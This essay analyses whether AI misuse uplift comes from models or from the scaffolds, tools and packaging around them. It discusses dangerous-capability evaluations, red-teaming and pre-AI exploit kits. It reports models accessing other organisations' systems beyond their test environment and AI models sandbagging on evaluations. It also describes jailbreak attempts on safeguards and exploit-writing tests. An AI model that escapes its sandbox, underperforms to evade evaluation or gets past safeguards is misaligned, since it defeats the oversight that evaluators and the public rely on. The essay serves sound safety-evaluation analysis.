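# Does AI misuse uplift come from models or from the tools built around them?

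## What counts as the model, what counts as the wrapper, and how is uplift measured?

Misuse uplift is how much using an AI system raises someone's chance of doing harm, compared with the best means they have without it. Researchers study it mostly for cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. Such a system is usually built around a large language model, a trained network that turns input text into output text. Ordinary software around the model supplies it with instructions and files, runs the commands it writes, tests the results and packages everything as a usable product. Both the model and this software can contribute to uplift, and people who study AI risk disagree about how much each contributes.

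The disagreement matters because safety rules mostly apply to models. The European Commission says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" under the European Union's AI Act. Yet the Act's duties to manage systemic risk fall on the companies that provide general-purpose models, which must also consider how a model might act as an agent. AI developers' own safety policies also focus on models. They rely on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. A developer tests a new model, compares the result with the threshold and decides whether to release it.

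Offenders use whole systems. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI use among cybercriminals, describes how most cybercrime runs on ready-made services, code and scripts that circulate underground. Testing the model is roughly the right approach if the model supplies most of the danger. But if the surrounding software supplies much of it, an unchanged model that passed its test in January could become dangerous in June because somebody wrote a better program to run it.

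### The model and the layers around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the terms "model" and "system" badly muddled. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the world. Under the paper's test, an element belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after deployment. Weights meet all three conditions. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text, can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it contains no trained parameters and so belongs to the system. A database that the model consults belongs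 to the system for the same reason.

Courts have already had to distinguish the model from the wrapper. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted an application's developers over obscene output. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the output.

The wrapper is everything in the system except the model. It has up to six layers: access, tools, a scaffold, a workflow, checking and packaging. To see what they do in a harmless task, suppose a shopkeeper has twelve monthly sales spreadsheets and wants one clean file with no duplicate invoices.

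In a plain chat she has access to a model and little else. She describes the problem, the model writes a short program, and she saves and runs it. It crashes because the columns in the March file have different names. She pastes the error message into the chat and runs the corrected program. She does much of the work herself, since she has to copy text back and forth, run the code, notice failures and decide when the job is done. A shopkeeper who did not know how to run a program could not use the code, however good it was.

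Code editors with a built-in model removed some of that labour. Hughes and colleagues describe how these editors pick out relevant files and place them in front of the user's request, so the model receives March's odd column names before it writes anything. Coding agents went further and, by the same account, needed two developments. Developers trained models to write function calls, which are structured requests such as "read this file". They also built software that finds those requests in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results. The functions a model can call this way are its tools. The software that runs this exchange is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness.

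*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines the scaffold, or harness, as three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. *C* uses the current state of the job to select the text the model will see. After the model responds with an action, *U* executes it, records what happened and updates the state. *T* then determines whether the loop stops or repeats. Under this definition, an agent is always a pair (*m*, *h*) of one model and one harness, and its score belongs to the pair.

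The remaining three layers are workflow, checking and packaging. A workflow fixes the order of the steps and gives each one its own tested prompt. Here, the steps are to list the columns in every file, merge the files, and then remove duplicates. Checking compares the result with something known in advance. The merged file should have the same total as the twelve originals after accounting for duplicates, and if it doesn't, the program sends the job back. Packaging turns all this into a product, such as a "merge my sales" button that an accounting company sells and the shopkeeper can press without knowing there is a program behind it. The model's weights can stay the same from the first version to the last.

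These layers help in different ways, so "the effect of the wrapper" is an imprecise phrase. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service jobs for a retailer. Some agents received a prewritten plan for the task, while others received a placebo of the same length, made of shuffled words from the company's policy. The real plans raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a wide 90% interval of roughly 1 to 13. They also tested an automatic checker that reviewed finished jobs, which rejected 61% of the failures and 17% of the successes. The checker could not raise the success rate because it ran after the work was over, but it helped the user decide which results to trust.

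The boundary between model and wrapper also changes over time. Function calling began as software around the model and now depends partly on training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines whether, in general, a model of the same size can learn to reproduce what a model achieves with a scaffold. Where it can, a gain that researchers credit to the wrapper one year can come from the model's weights the next. Any division of credit therefore applies only to particular models at a particular time.

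### Uplift and the choice of baseline

With these terms, uplift for an actor *a* who uses a model *m* inside a wrapper *w* is a difference between two probabilities:

**U(a, m, w) = P(success | a, m, w) − P(success | a, best alternative without m)**

The actor appears in both terms because the same system helps different people by different amounts. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise or a laboratory. A model may supply rungs that a novice lacks but nothing that an expert needs. "Success" also needs a precise definition, because a fraudster's chance of deceiving one chosen victim differs from the chance of deceiving anyone out of ten thousand. A system may barely change the first but greatly increase the second by making it easier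 to try many people.

Most of the difficulty is in the second term, the best alternative, which has to include the ordinary, non-AI tools that come with the wrapper. Suppose the shopkeeper's package contains a conventional duplicate-finder as well as a language model, and that, with invented numbers, she succeeds 5% of the time with a search engine, 40% with the duplicate-finder and no model, and 60% with the full package. A study that compares the package with the search engine would find 55 points of uplift, but the model is responsible for only 20 of them. A misuse study would make the same error if it gave one group an AI agent loaded with professional security software and the other group a web browser, then attributed the whole difference to AI.

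The alternatives also include other AI models, but researchers disagree about using them as a baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes comparing the release of a downloadable model with existing tools and proprietary models, because a model that only repeats what is already cheap and available adds little risk. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the objection that total risk can climb without limit if each release only has to add a modest amount compared with the one before. For example, ten releases that each add 4 percentage points would take an actor from 2% to 42%, though no single comparison would show an increase of more than 4 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to the boiling frog.

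The alternative is a baseline without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of several kinds of attack first without significant AI use and then with it. AI is hard to exclude in studies with real people, because search engines now return AI-written answers and participants in the control group can open a chatbot at home. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, mentions control groups restricted to "2023 level online resources." A baseline without AI helps a government see how much AI has changed the danger overall, but an evaluation also needs the other baseline so that a developer can see what the new release would add.

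Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a research organisation, applied the term to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute used it only for harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another.

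Researchers can calculate uplift as a difference or a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. The paper recommends that every study also test AI working alone, to show whether the person contributed anything, and that researchers deliberately vary the scaffolding. A ratio has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks. It becomes infinite when the unaided person has no chance of success, which the paper treats as a useful warning that someone has gained an entirely new ability. But ratios exaggerate small changes. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold, but it adds only nine successes per thousand attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for differences by pointing out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark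 attacks. The difference is the better default for decisions about harm, and the formula above uses it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One actor attempts the same harmful task under four conditions: with an old model that anyone can already get, in a plain chat and then in a full wrapper, and with a new model in each of those two setups.

| Chance of success | Plain chat | Full wrapper |
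|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

The wrapper adds 18 points to the old model and 40 to the new one. The new model adds 28 points in chat and 50 in the wrapper. The difference between those two effects is the interaction, the extent to which the wrapper's effect depends on the model inside it:

**70 − 30 − 20 + 2 = 22 points**

An evaluator who compares the two models in chat would report an uplift of 28 points from the new release. An actor who has the wrapper and would otherwise have used the old model in it gains 50 points. The 22-point difference is the interaction between model and wrapper, which a chat test cannot measure, however carefully it is run.

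How much of the total rise, 68 points, should go to the model? The answer depends on which part comes first. Add the model first and it earns 28 points; add it second and it earns 50. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages over all the possible orders. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *Compositional RL* (2026) lists: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the outcome gets none, and shares add when games are combined. In the example:

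- Model: (28 + 50) / 2 = **39 points**
- Wrapper: (18 + 40) / 2 = **29 points**

These shares are fair in a precise sense, but they can mislead. The model's 39 points are the 28 it adds alone plus half of the 22-point interaction, and the wrapper's 29 are the 18 it adds alone plus the other half. Someone who read only the shares might expect the wrapper to add 29 points to any model, which is wrong for both models in the table. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) gives a real example from training AI search agents. With one small model, improving the reasoning component alone raised the score by 0.1 points, but that component's Shapley value was 10.3, nearly all of it from combinations with other components.

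A second difficulty is that whether the model and the wrapper "reinforce" each other depends on the scale used. In percentage points they do, since the wrapper raises the new model's success rate by more than the old model's. But statisticians often prefer odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a probability has little room to rise once it nears 100%. The wrapper raises the old model's odds about twelve times, from 1 in 49 to 1 in 4, and the new model's only about five times, from 3 in 7 to 7 in 3. On the logarithm of the odds, the interaction is about −0.8, which means the wrapper does less for the better model.

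Both scales are valid. Percentage points are the right unit for decisions about release, because expected harm rises with the number of successful attacks. Log-odds suit researchers testing whether two causes do more together than their separate strengths would predict, after accounting for the 100% ceiling on success rates. Readers can be misled when a study reports "synergy" on one scale and they interpret it on the other. The simplest remedy is to publish all four numbers.

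Research on scaffolds often uses a third summary, the share of variance. Wang and colleagues split each score into an overall average, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction and run-to-run noise, then square and add up each part. In the invented table, the model accounts for 61% of the variance, the wrapper for 34% and the interaction for 5%. The interaction therefore looks almost negligible, even though it caused the chat test to miss 22 points of uplift. Variance shares also depend on which models and wrappers a study includes. If one of a study's five models is very weak, models will account for a large share of the variance.

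### Three positions

Some researchers and developers hold that the model is the bottleneck, because a scaffold can organise what a model is able to do but cannot supply an insight that the model never produces. Scaffolds are also easy to copy, whereas few companies can train a frontier model, so whoever controls the model controls the scarce ingredient. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, reports figures consistent with this view. In one scaffold for repairing software, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the share of solved problems from 49.0% to 73.2%. Scores for an older model, GPT-4o, ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for the Claude Opus 4 generation ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range also narrows on the log-odds scale, from about 0.74 to 0.24, so the 100% ceiling on scores does not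 fully explain the narrowing. These scores come from separate reports, not one controlled experiment. In security, where the dispute has centred on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Epoch AI puts that model's preview version about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks.

The rival view places the bottleneck in the system. Its best-known statement is *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), published in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue from the limited information a model receives. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, with a link to a malicious page that the model never receives. A model that could not write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. They also argue that most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns general biology, and that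 the harder obstacles are materials, laboratory work and dissemination. In another of their examples, a propagandist asks for accurate news summaries and adds the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that defences against misuse must mostly sit outside the model, such as in email scanners. They allow exceptions for output that is harmful in any context, such as sexual abuse imagery of children. They argue that evaluators should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing models and non-AI technology. In their view, red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. Red teams should instead build strong offensive pipelines to give early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead that work,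 because a developer that discovered how well its own model performed in such a pipeline would find the result awkward to admit and would have no fix to offer.

The essay's account of why refusals fail is persuasive, but it explains less about where capability comes from. A model's inability to tell a phishing email from a marketing email does not establish that the wrapper accounts for most of an attacker's success. One can agree with every example in the essay and still expect a stronger model to make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one. The essay's call for early warning is even based on the assumption that better models will change what adversaries can do. The essay is also dated in describing an AI system that automates a complex attack chain as a future possibility. CSIS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment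 and compromised another company's systems.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. O'Keefe objects mainly to blanket statements that rule out either approach. This argument is about where to intervene, and it is compatible with almost any answer about where uplift comes from.

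On the remaining view, the question has no general answer because the value of a model and the value of its wrapper depend on each other. The best current evidence for this view is *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses on each of three sets of computer tasks. On a set of 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. Switching to a leaner harness called PI lowered Claude's total to 19 and raised GPT's to 38. This is stronger evidence of interaction than anything in the invented table, because the two changes go in opposite directions on any scale, including percentage points and log-odds. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is small enough to be luck, but its 17-task drop is much harder to dismiss. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that a change of harness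 can reverse the ranking of models.

Wang and colleagues' results fall somewhere between the camps. Across five open-weight models and five harnesses, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. Most of the variation came from the models, but no harness was best for all of them. These experiments concerned software, office work and medical records, not crime. In those settings, the person running the agent wants it to succeed and nobody is defending against it.

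The complements view is awkward for regulators because they cannot test every pairing of model and wrapper, including those that nobody has built yet. An offender needs only one pairing that works, and can often buy it from someone who has already found it.

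## What do current dangerous-capability evaluations put around the model?

Most current cyber evaluations give the model a computer to work on, software that runs it in a loop, and hours or hundreds of turns to finish. Biology evaluations vary more. Some are still sets of questions, while others have a person use a model with web search and research tools. The complaint that safety tests cover only models without tools is therefore mostly out of date, although the tools evaluators put around a model differ from those an offender would build or buy.

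Cyber evaluations now give models enough tools to break into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A bare model could not have done this, because it only returns text. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, which the company says is standard for this kind of test.

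### Cyber tests

Developers publish a system card, a long account of tests and safeguards, alongside a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos with the safeguards off, to measure what the underlying model could do. It did not train the model further for hacking.

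One of these tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to write an exploit, which is code that turns a flaw into control over the software. The test scores its progress on 16 milestones, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. The model gets up to 300 turns, and Anthropic ran five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions. In the first, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the second, if it stopped early without a full exploit, the harness inserted a prompt to keep trying. The average rose from 11.80 milestones in the first condition to 12.61 in the second, and 222 of the 410 total runs ended in a full exploit. A prompt to keep going is about the simplest addition to a scaffold, so the small gain is weak evidence of what a better scaffold would do.

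Anthropic ran ExploitBench in the benchmark's standard harness rather than one suited to its own model. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the score may be well below the model's best, given how much scores shifted when the harness changed in Li and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but those tests measured whether the model would refuse malicious requests.

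Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave the models 50 categories of crash that an earlier model had found and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 in 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. But the test left out defences that an attacker would still have to get past in the complete browser, including the process sandbox, which confines anyone who has taken over one part of the program.

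Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model much less help than the Firefox test. The model must find a flaw itself in fully patched open-source software, starting from one of roughly 830 entry points with no clues about where to look. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much a supplied crash helps, but the 98% success rate on Firefox alone is a poor guide to what the model does unaided.

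The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a more realistic target. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, whereas capture-the-flag tasks normally have an intended solution. Both OpenAI models solved the range autonomously with their cyber safeguards disabled.

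### Biology tests

In biology evaluations, refusals can hide what a model knows. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, for its red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known weapons. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions.

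Some of the automated tests resemble exams. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In two longer tasks, the model worked as an agent to plan how to obtain a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found models ahead of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. These results cover knowledge and planning, and do not show that a person with the model could complete the physical work.

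Tests with human participants come closer to measuring uplift. In Anthropic's red teaming, participants generally had the helpful-only model with extended thinking, web search and research tools. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insight from a world-leading specialist). Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, it is hard to tell whether the third expert used the model badly, set a harder problem or had higher standards.

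In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Anthropic paired each of them with an expert in using language models, so the wrapper included human skill at getting results from the model. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is their opinion, and measuring uplift would require a comparable team working without AI.

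Anthropic ran a larger version for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the results. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The teams also ran into "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model. So the tools around the model held these teams back, and the same model with better tools might have scored higher.

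OpenAI's tests also range from questioning a nearly bare model to placing it in a simulated laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of them. In Bio-Probe, the model reads a hypothesis and experimental context, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results, so the model cannot have memorised them. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In a test by Sequitur Research, the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless stand-in organisms.

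Outside testers have to decide which safeguards to remove. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions with full production safeguards, a version without the external filters that screen biology conversations, and a version that also lacked the model's own trained safeguards. An early variant without filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA-synthesis screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. An evaluator who had received only the updated variant would have learned almost nothing about its ability, because it refused every time.

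| Test | What surrounded the model | Safeguards | People, attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ExploitBench | Vulnerable software and a standard harness | Off | No human help; 300 turns; five attempts per flaw in each condition |
| Anthropic: Firefox | Part of the browser and a set of known crashes | Off | No human help; five attempts per crash category |
| Anthropic: ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | Source code, an isolated computer and an input that triggers the flaw | Off | No human help; two or six hours |
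| AISI: Zero Energy | A simulated company network | Cyber safeguards off | No human help |
| Anthropic: biology red teaming | Extended thinking, web search and research tools | Mostly a helpful-only version | Panels of experts and non-experts |
| Anthropic: crop-disease exercise | The same tools, plus an expert in language models | Mostly a helpful-only version | Five biologists; 16 hours |
| SecureBio: biology benchmarks | Benchmark tasks | Three levels, from none to full production | First findings after four days |

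Anthropic states the limits on its cyber tests in turns or hours. Neither measures how much computing an attempt used, so it is hard to compare the effort with what an attacker could afford. The card also reports tests of teams of cooperating agents in its chapter on general capabilities, but it describes no such set-up for its cyber tests.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation

Elicitation can change a result as much as a new model does. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The techniques it lists are better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer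 poorly between models or tasks. It wrote the protocol as a checklist for researchers, to make the experiments easier to reproduce and compare.

The first part of the checklist covers experimental design. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scaffold until it solves 18 of 20 practice tasks. If the researcher also uses those tasks for the final score, the score partly reflects how well the scaffold fits them, and it may fall sharply on new ones. The researcher therefore needs separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

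AISI also wants its teams to share results in a common format, including techniques that failed, so others don't repeat them. The last part is craftsmanship, which means that before drawing a conclusion, researchers look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. If a model fails a hacking task because its command line kept crashing, the result doesn't measure its hacking ability. AISI leaves the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, which seems sensible because the methods change with every generation of models.

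AISI also points out in the protocol that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing. A single maximum score could therefore overstate the risk from a novice with a chatbot while describing a well-funded group fairly well. It's also useful to know how much effort it took to reach that score. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments may help forecast models' capabilities.

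### Can a red team stand in for an attacker?

A developer cannot observe every future attacker, so it hires people to play the part. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the reasoning in four steps. The developer specifies the harm it wants to measure, builds a safer task that resembles it, brings out the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the harm itself. If the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they represent, their best result should be an upper limit:

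**best result by an attacker ≤ best result by the red team < dangerous level**

A test can establish the second inequality. The first is an assumption about people, and Redwood says that assessing it means comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists it represents, and its members are probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it too. The assumption is also easier to defend when testers have an advantage that attackers lack, such as a model that does not refuse. Testers need such an advantage because one successful attempt shows that the model can do something, but a hundred failures may only mean that nobody found the right set-up.

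Redwood acknowledges that a red team cannot match the whole open-source community. Organised crime raises a similar problem. A lone offender may be less skilled than any contractor, but if he can rent a tool that specialists spent a year building, the red team has to match the specialists. How large a group the red team has to match therefore depends on which tools are for sale as well as on who is likely to attack.

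The effort behind some current tests is small by that standard. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. That is about two working weeks for one person, although other firms and Anthropic's own staff also tested the safeguards. Trajectory Labs obtained no working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it obtained one with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, in which case Fable added little. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would show whether that is true.

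As scaffolds and training methods improve, the limit found by an old test gradually stops reflecting what attackers can do. Redwood's argument applies to what it calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For changing conditions, Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance and responding if the result becomes dangerous. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers. After an open-weight release, the developer can still repeat the test but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

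Even a red team with enough skill and time can get a misleadingly low result if the model underperforms. The model might hold back strategically, which researchers call sandbagging, or retain an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it. It might also imitate how a person would solve a problem when another method would suit it better. Redwood cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A red team that coached a model to work like a human expert could therefore lower its performance.

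Training the model on the dangerous task can remove some of this underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms during that training. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbagged on only one of the five test tasks, the training would not have corrected it. Anthropic's cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 used prompting and a harness, so they don't rule out that more specialised training would reveal further ability.

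### What the rules ask for

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to evaluations that match the elicitation abilities relevant misusers would realistically have, and the tools and scaffolding signatories expect to be used with the model. Testing the bare model is therefore not sufficient under the code. How much elicitation the code requires depends on what counts as realistic, because a buyer with no skill at elicitation can still benefit from the seller's skill.

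American guidance emphasizes added risk. CSIS argues that evaluations should measure how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, and compares this to the marginal-risk approach in updated guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A benchmark score alone would not meet that standard because there is no baseline to compare it with.

Companies still have to turn such principles into thresholds. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet both the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework's higher cyber tier begins when a model has novel offensive abilities and can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously". Models in the lower tier still need human input for large operations. A model would therefore stay in the lower tier if it did most of a criminal team's work but needed the team to fill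 the gaps, even if it let the team carry out many times more attacks. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but still added further safeguards to the public version.

### Packaging, existing operations and later improvements

All the elicitation techniques on AISI's list aim to improve a model's output. Packaging can raise uplift even when the output is no better, by making it usable for someone who could not have asked for it or checked it. Anthropic's biology exercises suggest that this matters. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and invented figures in the model's plans, and users carried these forward unless they knew how to challenge the model. Anthropic's science fellows, who took part in the red teaming, said they had to draw on their own expertise to phrase useful questions. A package with tested prompts and automatic checks could supply some of that expertise, but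 the exercises did not include one, so they do not show how much it would help a novice.

Anthropic considers something like packaging when it rates the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Its scale includes how much human effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into an attack and how easily an offender can obtain the jailbreak. It would make sense to rate harmful capabilities on similar factors, but the ExploitBench and Firefox scores measure only how far the model got.

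Most tests also start with only one model and one target. An established fraud gang already has contact lists, stolen accounts and people to move the money, so a model that only writes better messages could be more useful to the gang than to a beginner. AISI (2026) has developed an evaluation of how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which are closer to this kind of crime than a software exploit is. Real victims are harder to include in a test. When Anthropic tested a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on running covert influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with its higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

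Changes after release get some attention. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on all its models, and the latest, from August 2026, covers the position up to 15 July. But reassessment can miss an improvement that outsiders make. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep current models below the higher biology threshold, and he doubts that Anthropic's method will detect this in advance. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable if risk rises mainly with new models, but a better wrapper for an old model would not trigger a new trial.

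## What did packaging do for cybercrime before AI?

Before AI, packaging let people with little technical skill carry out attacks that specialists had already worked out. The attack techniques were often old or public, so sellers mostly added the wrapper around them. That makes these older markets a useful test of what a wrapper can do by itself. Researchers could record attacks, prices and customer numbers, but nobody measured what the same customers would have managed without the product, so uplift has to be inferred from use.

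### Exploit kits

An exploit kit was a program on a web server that attacked the browsers of people who visited. Its author bundled exploits for flaws in browsers and in add-ons such as Flash and Java. When a visitor arrived, the kit detected which software they were running and chose a matching exploit. If the visitor hadn't installed the relevant security update, the kit installed malware supplied by the customer. The customer did not need to understand any of the exploits.

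*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) described the businesses that grew up around these kits. Early developers sold licences for a one-time fee. A kit called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by about 2012. The developer of Blackhole, the most popular kit, rented out servers with the kit already installed for up to $500 a month, which covered hosting, new exploits and customer support. Renters still had to find victims, but they could buy web traffic from other businesses. One of these businesses paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 for every thousand visitors they sent. Some services combined all the steps, so a customer only had to supply the malware and pay for installations.

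Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9–14% of visitors. A thousand visitors cost the middleman at most $3 and at that rate would yield 90 to 140 infected computers, or about three cents per computer before the rent and the middleman's profit. The figures come from different sources and the infection rate is anecdotal, so this is only a rough guide to how cheap the attacks had become.

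To measure how common the kits were, Grier and colleagues started with 77,000 malicious web addresses found by Google's Safe Browsing service. They collected more than 10,000 malware programs from these addresses and a list of known kit sites, ran them in isolation and grouped them by behaviour. About 47% of the domains that victims visited first led to an exploit kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. Another 49% led directly to a malware file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. The 92% of addresses attributed to kits in the paper's summary seems to include these direct links, so 47% is the safer figure.

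The kits also needed constant upkeep. The domains that hosted the attacks lasted a median of 2.5 hours because defenders kept finding and blocking them. Someone who bought the software once, without ongoing support, would soon have had a kit that nobody could reach.

In October 2013 Russian police arrested Blackhole's alleged author, who called himself Paunch, and about a dozen other people. By then he had more than 1,000 customers and was earning $50,000 a month, according to figures from the security firm Group-IB published by the news site Krebs on Security (2013). Cisco Talos, a threat research group, saw use of Blackhole fall almost to zero after 9 October and found that the kit's exploits, which had changed faster before the arrest, were about a week and a half old. Many users moved to rival kits such as Angler, according to Packet Storm's *Blackhole's back*. But by mid-2014 Cisco counted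 87% fewer active exploit kits than before the arrest, and no kit had taken Blackhole's place as leader.

This is good evidence that the service around the exploits mattered. The arrest did not fix any browsers or remove the exploits already in the kit, yet customers stopped using it within weeks. It's harder to say which part of the service mattered to them. The updates stopped, the site that disguised Blackhole's code from antivirus software went offline, and some customers may have been frightened. Cisco also counted kits rather than victims, and the number of victims may have fallen by much less.

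### The commercial feedback loop

Paunch's team spent part of its income on making the product work more often. In January 2013 Krebs on Security reported that an associate had advertised a $100,000 budget for new browser exploits. The advertisement also offered to buy improvements to public exploits and anything else that would raise the infection rate. The newest exploits went into a second kit, Cool, which cost $10,000 a month. A French researcher who tracked both kits noticed that after he publicised a new exploit in Cool, it soon turned up in Blackhole, so customers of the cheaper kit also got improvements that Cool's customers had paid for.

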